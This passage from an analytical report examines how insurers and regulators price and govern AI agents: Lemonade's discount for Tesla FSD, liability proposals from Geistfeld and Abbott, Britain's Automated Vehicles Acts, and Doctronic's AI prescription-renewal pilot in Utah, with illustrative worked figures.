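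Lemonade has given little information that would help an outsider choose between these. On its July 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked what the company had learned about the frequency and cost of FSD claims. Tim Bixby, the chief financial officer, replied that it was "awfully early", that the number of customers was small, and that Lemonade had not released any real data. He added that the 50% was Lemonade's own figure, based on data it had analysed, and that public figures pointed to savings of that size or more.

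Lemonade probably had few FSD claims of its own when it chose the discount. According to its website, it connected to Tesla cars in December 2025, about six weeks before it announced the product. The launch release gives no claim counts, mileage or average claim cost. A fuller justification may be in the car insurance rate filings that most states require insurers to submit to the regulator.

### Tesla's numbers

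Tesla publishes much more, though in support of its own product. Its *Article 39*, safety evidence assembled to get FSD approved in Europe, covers nearly 2 billion FSD miles from 2025. It compares them with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. FSD had 69% fewer major collisions on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collector roads (which link local streets to arterials), and 40% fewer on local roads. Lemonade's 50% discount falls in the middle of that range.

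With so many miles, chance is a minor problem, but owners choose when to turn FSD on, which could bias the comparison. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult situations such as construction zones. It calls its results "observational associations", not causal estimates.

Suppose, for illustration, that people have 1 crash per million easy miles and 4 per million hard miles, and that FSD is equally safe on both. Owners drive as many easy miles as hard ones, and use FSD for 80% of the easy miles and 20% of the hard ones. FSD would then have 1.6 crashes per million miles, against 3.4 for human driving. It would appear 53% safer even though it had prevented no crashes. Tesla's breakdown by road type removes some of this bias, but difficulty also varies within each type, since a local road is easier at noon than on a wet night.

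Such a bias would mislead a regulator deciding whether the software is safe, but an insurer can tolerate it. The insurer needs to predict claims on FSD miles, whatever causes them, and in this example half price would be about right. The discount, however, gives owners a reason to keep FSD on when driving gets hard. If they used it for every mile, its crash rate in the example would rise to 2.5 per million miles, 47% above the rate that would justify half price.

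### The person who still has to watch

FSD is at most a borderline AI agent, because its driver must supervise it continuously. The driver prevents some crashes by taking over in time, so the low claim rate on FSD miles is partly due to the driver. The discount is therefore poor evidence of how FSD would perform without supervision.

Takeovers also complicate the count. If the software drifts towards a parked van and the owner grabs the wheel a second before impact, the insurer needs a rule for whether that was an FSD crash, and the launch release does not give one. Counting the crash as human driving would make FSD look safer and the owner look worse.

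Wininger argued on the February call that traditional rating factors, such as credit scores and marital status, "lose touch with reality altogether" when no human is driving. But with a percentage discount, the price still seems to depend on the human. If the discount comes off each owner's own rate, an owner who pays 6 cents a mile will pay 3 with FSD on, and a riskier one who pays 12 will pay 6. That is reasonable while the owner's attention still matters. It would make less sense if the cars drove themselves, because the same software would be driving both.

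The discount could also affect who buys the policy. The riskier owner saves twice as much per mile and has more reason to sign up. But heavy FSD users may have long, easy commutes. It is hard to guess which effect is larger, so a discount based on the whole Tesla fleet could be too large or too small for Lemonade's customers.

### A small bet by a growing insurer

The discount has helped Lemonade find customers. *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile* (Phillips, 2026) reports Lemonade's statement that about 70% more potential customers were buying the FSD product than a comparable ordinary one. Lemonade's chief executive, Daniel Schreiber, told investors in July that demand for car insurance was very sensitive to price, and that the company could accept thinner margins in order to grow because its costs were low. A discount funded by low costs is not evidence that the software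 drives safely.

Lemonade loses money if it has underestimated the risk, which makes its price more credible than an advertisement. But the loss may be small. Suppose it has 5,000 FSD customers who each drive 600 FSD miles a month, and it charges 1 cent a mile too little. It would lose $360,000 a year. The company lost $43.7 million in a single quarter of 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3*). An insurer in that position might sensibly pay a few hundred thousand dollars for publicity and driving data, even if it doubted the 50% discount.

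### What older claims data found

Independent claims studies of simpler systems give some reason for caution. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. HLDI and its sister body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), have looked for a benefit from partial automation, which keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. IIHS (2024) summarised the results for Nissan and BMW. The table compares cars with and without these features on property damage liability claims, which cover damage to other people's vehicles.

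| Features | Nissan Rogue, 2017–19 | BMW and Mini, 2013–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 8% fewer claims | 13% fewer claims |
| Adaptive cruise control added | No further benefit | 25% fewer claims |
| Lane centring added (partial automation) | No further benefit | No significant further benefit |

HLDI could not tell whether the system was on at the time of a crash, or what kind of road the car was on. If drivers used partial automation for 10% of their miles and it halved claims on those miles, total claims would fall by only about 5%, which a study of all claims could easily miss. The drop would be even smaller if they used it mostly on freeways, where claims per mile are low. The cars were also between five and eleven years old by 2024, and their systems could do far less than FSD. The results are therefore compatible with Lemonade's 50% discount.

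Jessica Cicchino of IIHS tried to get around the problem by using police crash records from 17 states, which did show the type of road. Rogues with partial automation were in 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, compared with 49% fewer for Rogues with just warning and emergency braking. But the apparent benefit of partial automation was the same on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system and where, below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights. In the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane departure crashes.

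Lemonade can avoid the headlight problem because it compares the same car in two modes. It also knows which mode the car was in, information HLDI lacked. With enough customers, its records could answer the question much better than the older studies did.

The evidence is stronger for features that step in only when something goes wrong. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes an HLDI study of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Automatic emergency braking alone was associated with 13% fewer property damage liability claims. The largest bundle, which added features such as pedestrian detection, lane departure prevention and automatic braking in reverse, was associated with 39% fewer. It was also associated with 21% fewer bodily injury claims, though this result was not statistically significant. The bigger bundles also had newer versions of the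 basic features, so the gain did not come only from adding more features.

Claims for those Mazdas fell by 39% even though people were driving them, so an insurer should give credit for active safety features on every mile, not just the miles FSD drives. Tesla's figures show how FSD could wrongly get the credit for these features. On arterial roads, the reduction in major collisions with FSD rises from 69% to 90% if the comparison is with Teslas that lack active safety features. Part of that larger reduction is probably due to emergency braking.

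The Mazda study also found that most features raised the average cost of a claim. Sensors are expensive to replace, and the features mainly prevent cheap, low-speed crashes, so the crashes that remain cost more on average. Total losses for property damage liability still fell for nearly every feature. If FSD halved the number of claims but raised their average cost by 20%, expected losses would fall by 40%, not 50%. Teslas are already expensive to repair. Recamara gives this as the main reason they cost about $4,149 a year to insure, against $2,513 for the average car.

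Tesla's crash data may also say little about the most common car insurance claims. Low-speed incidents in parking lots make up the bulk of claims, according to IIHS. Tesla describes its collision measures in terms of airbag deployments and events that nearly set off the restraint system, and a scraped bumper usually wouldn't cause either.

### A price for each software version

Lemonade's models account for each car's software version and sensor quality. In principle, this lets an insurer lower premiums after an update that prevents crashes and raise them after one that causes crashes.

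Claims arrive too slowly for this to work well with a small customer base. The 5,000 invented customers drive 3 million FSD miles a month. If they have property damage claims at half of Swiss Re's human rate of 3.08 per million miles, Lemonade will see about five such claims a month. An update that made FSD 50% worse would raise that to about seven, but seven claims in a month could also happen by chance. Lemonade would need enough driving to produce about 36 claims at the old rate to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard significance test. That would take about 23 million miles, or nearly eight months, and Tesla would probably have issued several more updates by then. All Tesla owners together drive that many FSD miles in less than five days.

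Lemonade must therefore price a new version mainly on the record of earlier ones, or use data that arrives sooner than claims. Tesla reports, for example, that emergency braking activates 74% to 84% less often with FSD than in manual driving. Such data is useful but ambiguous, because an update might reduce hard braking either because the car anticipates danger better or because it fails to react to some dangers.

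Wininger said at the launch that "the safer FSD software becomes, the more our prices will drop", but Lemonade has not so far committed to raising prices after a bad update. An increase would also penalize the wrong party. If the FSD rate in the worked bill went from 3 cents to 4, the owner would pay $6 more a month, and Tesla, which wrote the update, would pay nothing. The increase would affect Tesla only if owners complained or stopped using FSD.

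A stronger response would be to withdraw the discount from a bad version, which would cost the same owner $18 a month. Lemonade's minimum firmware requirement is already a rule of this kind. If several large insurers refused to discount the same release, Tesla would have a commercial reason to fix it quickly.

### When the manufacturer holds the data

An insurer making such a decision needs information that Tesla controls. Tesla's systems record whether FSD was on, and Tesla decides what outside companies can read through the data link. Tesla could narrow that access. It could also change how it records a takeover, and Lemonade might then struggle to tell whether an update had made the software safer or only changed what counts as a takeover. The discount also benefits Tesla by making FSD cheaper to use.

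Tesla also competes with Lemonade by selling car insurance. Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026) reports that New York's regulators rejected a filing from Tesla's insurance company because it would have covered only Teslas. Where Tesla does sell insurance, it can price FSD using records from its whole fleet, while Lemonade has only its own customers' data and whatever else Tesla shares or publishes. Because Lemonade depends on Tesla for data, it is not well placed to accuse Tesla of releasing a dangerous update.

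Regulators could reduce this dependence when they review rates. They could require an insurer that wants an FSD discount to submit claims and mileage by driving mode and software version. They could also require Tesla to give HLDI the mode record for each crash that leads to a claim. HLDI already has the claims, so with the mode records and matching mileage it could check the 50% discount against claims on Teslas covered by many insurers, including insurers that have no agreement with Tesla.

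## Writing the comparison into law: Geistfeld's proposal and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Neither Waymo's claims record nor Lemonade's discount has any legal force. If a driverless car injures somebody, an American court will usually have to decide whether the car was defective, however well the rest of the fleet drives. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2017 article in the California Law Review, Mark Geistfeld of New York University argued that the comparison with human drivers could settle most of that question, with help from the insurance premium. Britain has written a comparison with human drivers into law, but its standard is not the average driver, and ministers do not plan to use insurance claims to measure whether cars meet it.

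### Geistfeld's argument

Geistfeld argues that when software controls a car, nobody inside it can be a careless driver, so responsibility for the driving passes to the manufacturer. Victims would then sue under product liability law, which covers badly made units, unsafe designs and missing warnings. Carmakers already know how to deal with badly made units, so Geistfeld concentrates on design and warnings, according to *Where Tech Meets Tort* (Pankey, 2023), a survey of his article.

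Geistfeld's central premise is that one operating system drives every car in the fleet. Courts judge a human driver by the circumstances of the crash, because each person drives differently. Since a fleet in effect has a single driver, he would judge it by its results over all its miles. If the software was working as intended, the details of one crash would not matter.

Geistfeld then proposes that if tests before sale show convincingly that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, its design is reasonably safe and the manufacturer has met that part of its duty. This would spare courts a good deal of argument. Courts in most states ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost, while some still ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers expect.

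Even a car that is twice as safe will sometimes crash when nothing is broken, and the manufacturer must warn buyers of that risk. Few buyers would know how to use a crash rate per million miles, so Geistfeld would have the manufacturer disclose the annual premium for insuring the car, adjusted for its risk. Insurers could set this premium for the whole fleet because the same system drives every car and does so predictably. The premium would give buyers a safety rating in dollars, letting them compare a car that costs $700 a year to insure with one that costs $1,100. Disclosing it would satisfy the manufacturer's duty to warn, and victims would lose their last ground for suing the manufacturer over a crash in which the software worked properly.

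Because state laws differ, Geistfeld wants the federal road safety regulator to turn the testing and disclosure duties into national rules. Pankey includes compulsory software updates after sale among these rules. A manufacturer that complied with them would still be strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for faulty hardware and programming errors.

Waymo's insurance claims would pass the test of being twice as safe, even at the least favorable ends of the confidence intervals. But Waymo collected that record largely while carrying passengers, and Geistfeld wants proof before the cars are sold. Proving that cars cause half as many deaths before sale is impractical, because at the American death rate a manufacturer would need roughly 600 million test miles without a death. A workable rule would have to use injuries or minor crashes and assume that deaths fall in proportion.

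### What a good average can hide

A fleet can be twice as safe overall and still repeat one mistake that its manufacturer could correct, as Waymo's did with closed construction areas. Under Geistfeld's scheme, Waymo's liability would depend largely on whether a court called this a programming error, for which Waymo would be strictly liable, or the ordinary behaviour of a working system, which would be excused because the fleet was safe enough on average. The two are hard to tell apart in software that learns from data, because there may be no faulty line of code.

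The duty to update is a partial answer. Pankey imagines a self-driving Lexus that was never tested with a black cat on black pavement and later runs one over. Lexus studies the data and sends every car an update. This helps prevent the same accident, but someone must still decide which mistakes are worth correcting and how soon. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, would give the federal regulator a larger role in these decisions. The regulator would use the industry's own tracking and simulation tools to improve the rules step by step.

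A different weakness of the premium is that it depends on who must pay for what. Suppose a car's crashes cause $600 of harm a year on average, $400 of it to people outside the car. If the owner's policy must pay for all of it, the expected loss is $600. If the law gives outsiders no claim on that policy unless somebody was careless, and nobody was, the expected loss is $200. The car would look three times as safe even though it caused just as much harm. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, likewise expects premiums for self-driving cars to fall if courts judge them under a more lenient rule. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by having insurers calculate the disclosed figure under one assumed set of liability rules. Even without that, the premium would help a buyer compare two cars in the same state.

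Disclosure does nothing for a pedestrian, who never saw the premium and did not choose the car. Geistfeld would let bystanders sue for negligence if the manufacturer designed the car to protect its customers at the bystanders' expense. That seems right, but it does not help a pedestrian hit by a car that was designed to protect everyone equally.

Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) describes a plan by Families for Safe Streets, a victims' group, for an industry fund that would automatically compensate victims up to a threshold, without proof of fault. Companies would contribute by market share, so at first a careful company would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. They would settle the final bill among themselves afterwards, which would restore some of the incentive to be careful.

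### In Britain, the insurer pays first

Britain put this duty on the car's insurer. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims, who do not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can pay less if the victim was partly to blame, and it can limit cover for an owner who altered the software or failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety.

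This answers the pedestrian's objection better than a disclosed premium does. A cyclist with a broken leg gets paid without having to argue about the code, because that dispute is left to two companies with lawyers. More of the harm would also lead to claims, so British claims data on driverless cars should be closer to the true harm than American data.

The premium, however, could move further from it. If insurers pay victims £10 million and recover £7 million from a manufacturer, motor premiums need to cover only the remaining £3 million, plus loading. The manufacturer or its insurer bears the £7 million. Anyone comparing the car with human drivers would have to use the insurers' payments before recoveries.

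The 2018 Act is already in force, as Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes, but it seems never to have been used. The insurer's duty applies only to cars that the government has listed as automated, and according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the government had not listed any.

### What the 2024 Act requires

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces that list with a system of authorisation. The transport secretary may authorise a car only if it can drive itself "safely and legally" in the places and conditions where it will be used. To judge safety, the minister must consult a statement of principles. These principles must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer with them than without.

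One of those results can occur without the other. A car might drive as well as a careful person and still make the roads more dangerous, for example by attracting passengers who would otherwise take the train.

Geistfeld would excuse a single crash if the cars' average safety record were good. Under the 2024 Act, by contrast, the minister may suspend or withdraw an authorisation because a car commits one traffic infraction. The Act also deals with some of the data problems that Lemonade faces with Tesla. An authorisation must make it possible to tell which driving feature was on at any moment, and ministers can require companies to share information with insurers.

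Little of this was operating by late 2026. The part on authorisation was not yet in force in June, and the minister cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles. The government published a draft of them on June 17. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, said that comments would close on September 9 and that the final statement would go to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter to a parliamentary committee, reported that the government expected the full framework by late 2027.

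Some smaller parts of the Act take effect sooner. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its driving software since January 1, 2026. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services followed on May 15, according to Digital Policy Alert. In July the government laid regulations before Parliament on how companies may market automated vehicles, and these start on January 7, 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

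### Behaviour instead of a number

"Careful and competent" is already the test in British law for human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation on the draft principles, explains how it became the test for self-driving cars. The official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. The people they consulted disagreed, so they left the choice to ministers. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent driver, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some of them because they wanted a stricter standard.

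Some respondents to the latest round asked for a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport declined to set one. It expects that British fleets will, for some time, be too small to give statistically significant results, and collision figures arrive too late for a decision made before the cars are in use.

The draft therefore describes how cars should behave. They should obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, and respond to the emergency services. Waymo's trouble on California's freeways would have counted against it under at least two of these principles.

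A weakness of assessing behaviour is that it may not predict crash rates. The department believes that cars which behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers do, but it offers no measurements to support this. New human drivers have all passed a test of behaviour, yet they crash more than most drivers.

Statistics may still be used as supporting evidence. The consultation cites the comparison between Waymo and Swiss Re's benchmark for human drivers as a sign that driverless cars can do better than the average driver. But under the draft, any human data should also come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Swiss Re's benchmark would not qualify, because it covers American drivers and includes some who were drunk.

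### One car, three human standards

The comparison depends heavily on which human driver is chosen. Suppose that attentive, law-abiding people drive 90% of all miles and cause 2 injury crashes per million miles, while people who are drunk, distracted or speeding drive the other 10% and cause 20 per million. The average across all miles is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 crashes per million. Suppose also that the best available driver, perhaps a professional with a long clean record, causes 1 per million.

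| Injury crashes per million miles (invented) | Hurting people in vehicles | Hurting pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Careful and competent driver | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Best available driver | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Automated car | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The automated car causes 61% fewer total crashes than the average driver and 25% fewer than the careful driver, but 50% more than the best driver. It also passes Geistfeld's test, which here requires 1.9 crashes or fewer.

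The total does not show that the car injures more pedestrians and cyclists than even the average driver does, perhaps because it brakes late for people stepping off the kerb. Under the British draft, automated cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so a minister would have good reason to refuse this one. The car would still pass on Geistfeld's average, and the people it injured would have to prove that its designers had favoured the passengers.

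The average also changes when people drive differently. If the police halved the share of miles driven by drunk, distracted or speeding people, the average would fall to 2.9 and Geistfeld's limit to 1.45. The same car would then fail his test, though its driving hadn't changed. The British standard avoids this problem because the careful driver's rate would still be 2.0, but nobody has a good way to measure that rate.

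### Should people have to match the machine?

So far the law has measured machines against people. Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, proposes first making the law more lenient toward machines, and eventually measuring people against them.

Abbott begins with a human crane operator who mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. The victim must show that the operator was careless. If a computer running the crane makes the same mistake, the law treats it as a defective product, and the manufacturer is strictly liable. Abbott thinks this discourages companies from automating even where it would save lives. He proposes that if a manufacturer proves its machine is safer on average than a person, the manufacturer should be liable only if the machine does something that would be negligent in a person. Victims could challenge the proof. If Tesla predicted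 one death per 200 million miles and the real figure was one per 50 million, for example, Tesla would again be strictly liable.

Abbott therefore uses the fleet's average only to choose the rule, and then looks at the particular act. His approach handles correctable mistakes better than Geistfeld's does. If software that is excellent overall but bad at spotting lung cancer missed a tumour that a competent doctor would have found, there would still be liability.

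Other scholars disagree about whether machines need new rules. Abbott cites F. Patrick Hubbard, who thought existing law already struck a fair balance between innovation and compensation, and David Vladeck, who argued that injuries with no traceable defect might need separate rules. Hubbard's view is defensible, because strict liability gives a manufacturer a reason to prevent every crash worth preventing, and the maker of a much safer machine should have fewer claims to pay anyway.

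The more radical half of the proposal would change the standard of care, the conduct that a court requires of someone in a given role. Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would judge people by what a machine would have done. His example is a driver doing 40 miles an hour on a dry road when a child runs out 150 feet ahead. A person who takes a second and a half to react travels 88 feet before braking, then needs nearly 80 more to stop. An automated car, in Abbott's example, stops in about 100 feet. The person hits the child and would be liable under this standard, even though no human driver with ordinary reactions could have stopped in time.

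Courts already hold people to standards they cannot meet, so this would not be new, even if it looks unfair. Abbott describes a 1919 American case in which the court held a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a boy, because a reasonable driver could have stopped. Abbott would make exceptions where no machine existed or was available, where it was prohibitively expensive, or where there was an overriding reason to use a person, such as a regulation requiring one.

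Under a milder version, courts would keep the human standard but find that a reasonable person would have let the machine drive. Abbott rejects this because of cases like black ice. Suppose the software is ten times safer than people in general but only half as safe on ice. A driver who skids on ice where the software would also have skidded did no worse than the machine would have. The milder rule could still make her liable simply for driving, while Abbott's own rule would not.

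Judging people by the standard of machines would work mainly by making human driving more expensive to insure, since it could not make anyone's reactions faster. Abbott expects and welcomes that increase. In *Reasonable Robots* (2020), he repeated his case for treating machines more leniently, but the wider scheme remains a proposal.

Judging people by machines would also distort the human benchmark. Suppose people cause 4 injuries per million miles and courts now find them liable for 3, while a driverless fleet has 1 successful claim against it over the same distance. The fleet looks 67% safer on claims. If the new standard made people liable for 3.8 of the same 4 injuries, the fleet would look 74% safer, although nobody's driving had changed. An underwriter who used the new human claims to price the fleet would mistake a change in the law for a difference in safety.

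Abbott intends his rule to apply well beyond driving. Under it, a doctor could be liable for missing a tumour that affordable software would have found, even if most other doctors would have missed it too.

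## Doctronic in Utah: malpractice insurance for an AI prescriber

Doctronic, a start-up that Matt Pavelle and the physician Adam Oskowitz founded in 2023, runs an AI agent in Utah that renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The law normally reserves that decision for licensed professionals, so the state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company during a pilot announced in January 2026. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI itself.

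The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a renewal works. A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If it finds no problem, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The agent may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

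### How much a doctor checks

The agreement has three phases. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's founders have described a different scheme, in which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine and then a random 10% (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so if those are the categories, doctors would check 2,250 renewals before release. That is a better test than 250 patients in total, because the agent could not pass the test on blood pressure pills and then renew blood thinners alone.

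After that point the agreement is stricter. Suppose 1 renewal in 200 is unsafe, and each patient has one renewal. Doctors who check all 1,000 patients in the second phase will almost certainly see at least one unsafe renewal, but if they check a random 100, the chance is only 39%. The agreement also lists the measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

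The agreement took effect in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, so up to then a doctor had to approve every renewal. The record from that period is little evidence of how the agent would do alone, as with Tesla's software when a driver is supervising it. In October 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covered the pilot alongside newer ones by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

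### A policy nobody outside can read

Nolan reports that Doctronic says the malpractice policy ensures the AI "is held to the same legal standards as a doctor". Doctronic does not appear to have published the policy's wording, the insurer's name, the premium or the coverage limit. The state can't have relied on the policy much, since the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to carry malpractice insurance.

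A liability policy cannot set the standard of care, because courts decide it. The insurer may have agreed to treat the agent's renewals as professional services, as it would a doctor's, but a judge could still treat the agent as a product or find the physician behind it responsible. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts had not worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

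The policy's wording would show whether it covers a prescription renewal that no doctor has checked and how much it pays in total. If the limit were $3 million a year and one fault injured ten patients at $500,000 each, $2 million would go unpaid.

The claims record for Doctronic's AI also depends on whom the policy covers. The agreement allows a physician to be the named prescriber on a renewal without ever dealing with the patient. Utah promises not to discipline that physician for relying on the AI, but an injured patient can still sue the physician. If the physician's own insurer then pays, the loss may never appear in the AI's claims record.

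### Where the 99.2% comes from

Doctronic says its agent matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, which its website calls "99% Accuracy". The figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by members of the company's research group. The paper covers 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. In each visit, the agent questioned the patient by text and wrote a diagnosis and treatment plan, and then a clinician saw the patient by video. A language model from OpenAI compared the agent's plan with the clinician's and classified them as compatible in 496 of the 500 visits.

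None of this tested prescription renewals. The most common complaints were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, which usually pass within weeks. Someone renewing a prescription has to judge whether a medicine the patient may have taken for years is still right for them, which can depend on a recent blood test or a new diagnosis.

The clinicians also received the agent's notes before seeing the patient and were free to use them. A busy clinician who has just read a sensible plan will often adopt it, so the study probably overstates how often the clinicians and the agent would have agreed independently.

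In the same study, the agent's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits. A physician then reviewed 97 visits where the language model had found no match, and preferred the agent's notes in 35 and the clinician's in 9. The physician could tell which notes were the agent's. Still, these results suggest that some of the disagreements were probably the clinician's mistake.

The pilot's own figures are more relevant. In its first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. The agreement rate rises to 97% if approval by either physician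 counts as agreement.

That 97% is biased somewhat upward, because the second physician saw only the cases where the first had objected. The second physician might also have objected to some of the other 91%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison by reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

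### What an underwriter could do with 100,000 renewals

Suppose the agent recommends 100,000 renewals. The published figures imply very different numbers of disagreements.

| Measure | Rate of disagreement | Per 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment plans in the urgent-care study | 0.8% | 800 |
| The same, 95% interval | 0.2% to 1.9% | 200 to 1,900 |
| Utah renewals, first physician did not agree | 9% | 9,000 |
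| Utah renewals, neither physician agreed | 3% | 3,000 |

An underwriter who knew which row to trust still wouldn't know how many patients were harmed, because a disagreement may be harmless, as when one doctor wants a blood test now and another would wait. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements so far between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

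The physician and the agent can also agree on a harmful decision. The physicians in Utah judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys and the agent never learned of them, the physician could approve the same bad renewal, and the case would count as a success.

To convert disagreements into an expected loss, an underwriter needs to know how many patients are injured, how many of them file claims, and how much each claim costs. The next table uses invented figures for all three. It assumes that one in 20 injured patients files a claim and that each claim costs $300,000.

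| Invented assumption, per 100,000 renewals | Injuries | Claims | Cost of claims | Per renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the 800 disagreements cause an injury | 4 | 0.2 | $60,000 | $0.60 |
| 5% of the 800 disagreements cause an injury | 40 | 2 | $600,000 | $6.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 of the 99,200 agreed renewals causes an injury | 10 | 0.5 | $150,000 | $1.50 |

The first two rows both start from 0.8%, but their results differ by a factor of ten. In the second, claims alone cost more than the $4 fee. The third row shows that renewals everyone agreed on could cost an insurer more than the disputed ones, because there are so many more of them.

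Doctors' reviews are useful to an underwriter because they come within days, while claims take years, and because they show which drugs cause trouble. If the reviewers also recorded what would probably have happened to the patient in each disputed case, an underwriter could begin to estimate the missing numbers.

### How insurers price a physician

Malpractice insurers usually charge per physician per year, and the price depends heavily on specialty. *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?* gives the American Medical Association's figures for Philadelphia in 2022: $31,909 for an internist, $105,013 for a general surgeon and $185,565 for an obstetrician. The obstetrician pays nearly six times as much as the internist, partly because an injured baby may need care for life.

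Premiums also depend on place, since laws and juries differ. The Salt Lake Tribune's *As states lose OB-GYNs, some — including Utah — look to limit medical malpractice* (2026) describes an award of nearly $1 billion to the family of a girl injured at birth in a Utah hospital. It also reports that in 2025 Utah gave doctors' income and personal assets more protection from patients' lawsuits. An underwriter can apply this part of the method directly to Doctronic by using its patients' location.

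An insurer also looks at a doctor's own claims, but one doctor has so few that the credibility formula gives them little weight, and the premium depends mostly on the class average. A newly qualified internist in Philadelphia can therefore buy insurance on her first day, because the insurer knows what claims against the thousands of internists before her have cost.

Doctronic has no claims history, but neither does the new internist. The bigger problem is that Doctronic has no rating class. The doctors who renew prescriptions now are the obvious substitute, but insurers price them for everything they do in a year, not for each renewal. If renewals account for 2% of the Philadelphia internist's premium and she signs 5,000 a year, each one costs her about 13 cents to insure. If they account for 10%, each costs 64 cents. There seems to be no published estimate of that share, so nobody outside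 an insurer could say whether a dollar per renewal would be cheap or expensive for an AI.

Malpractice claims also arrive late. A patient who stays too long on a steroid may not break a hip for years, and a lawsuit takes longer still. Many malpractice policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so first-year premiums are low for almost anyone. If 100,000 renewals eventually led to two claims on average, and a tenth of claims came within a year, there would be an 82% chance of no claims in the first year. So a low first premium for Doctronic would be weak evidence that its agent was safe. By the time most claims came in, the company might have replaced the model that caused them.

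The Doctors Company's *Industry and Company News* reports that the frequency of claims against physicians has begun to rise slowly after two decades of staying flat. If that continues, an AI with a constant claim rate will compare better with doctors each year.

Malpractice insurers' public statements on AI have mostly been about doctors who use it as a tool. In May 2025, ProAssurance's *AI in Healthcare* (2025) warned that insurers had often written their policies before AI and were rethinking how they assess risk. Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that some insurers were adding riders, or selling specialised cover, for practices that rely heavily on AI. A white paper for the same insurer advised clinicians to document everything they do (Catherman, 2025), which is sensible for a doctor with an AI assistant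 but gives an underwriter little help with an agent that works without a doctor.

### Comparing the AI with a hurried clinic

The state has itself compared Doctronic with human prescribers. In a memorandum of May 6, 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full health record. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but a full record may also show that a patient's kidneys are failing, that she is pregnant, or that a specialist recently stopped the drug.

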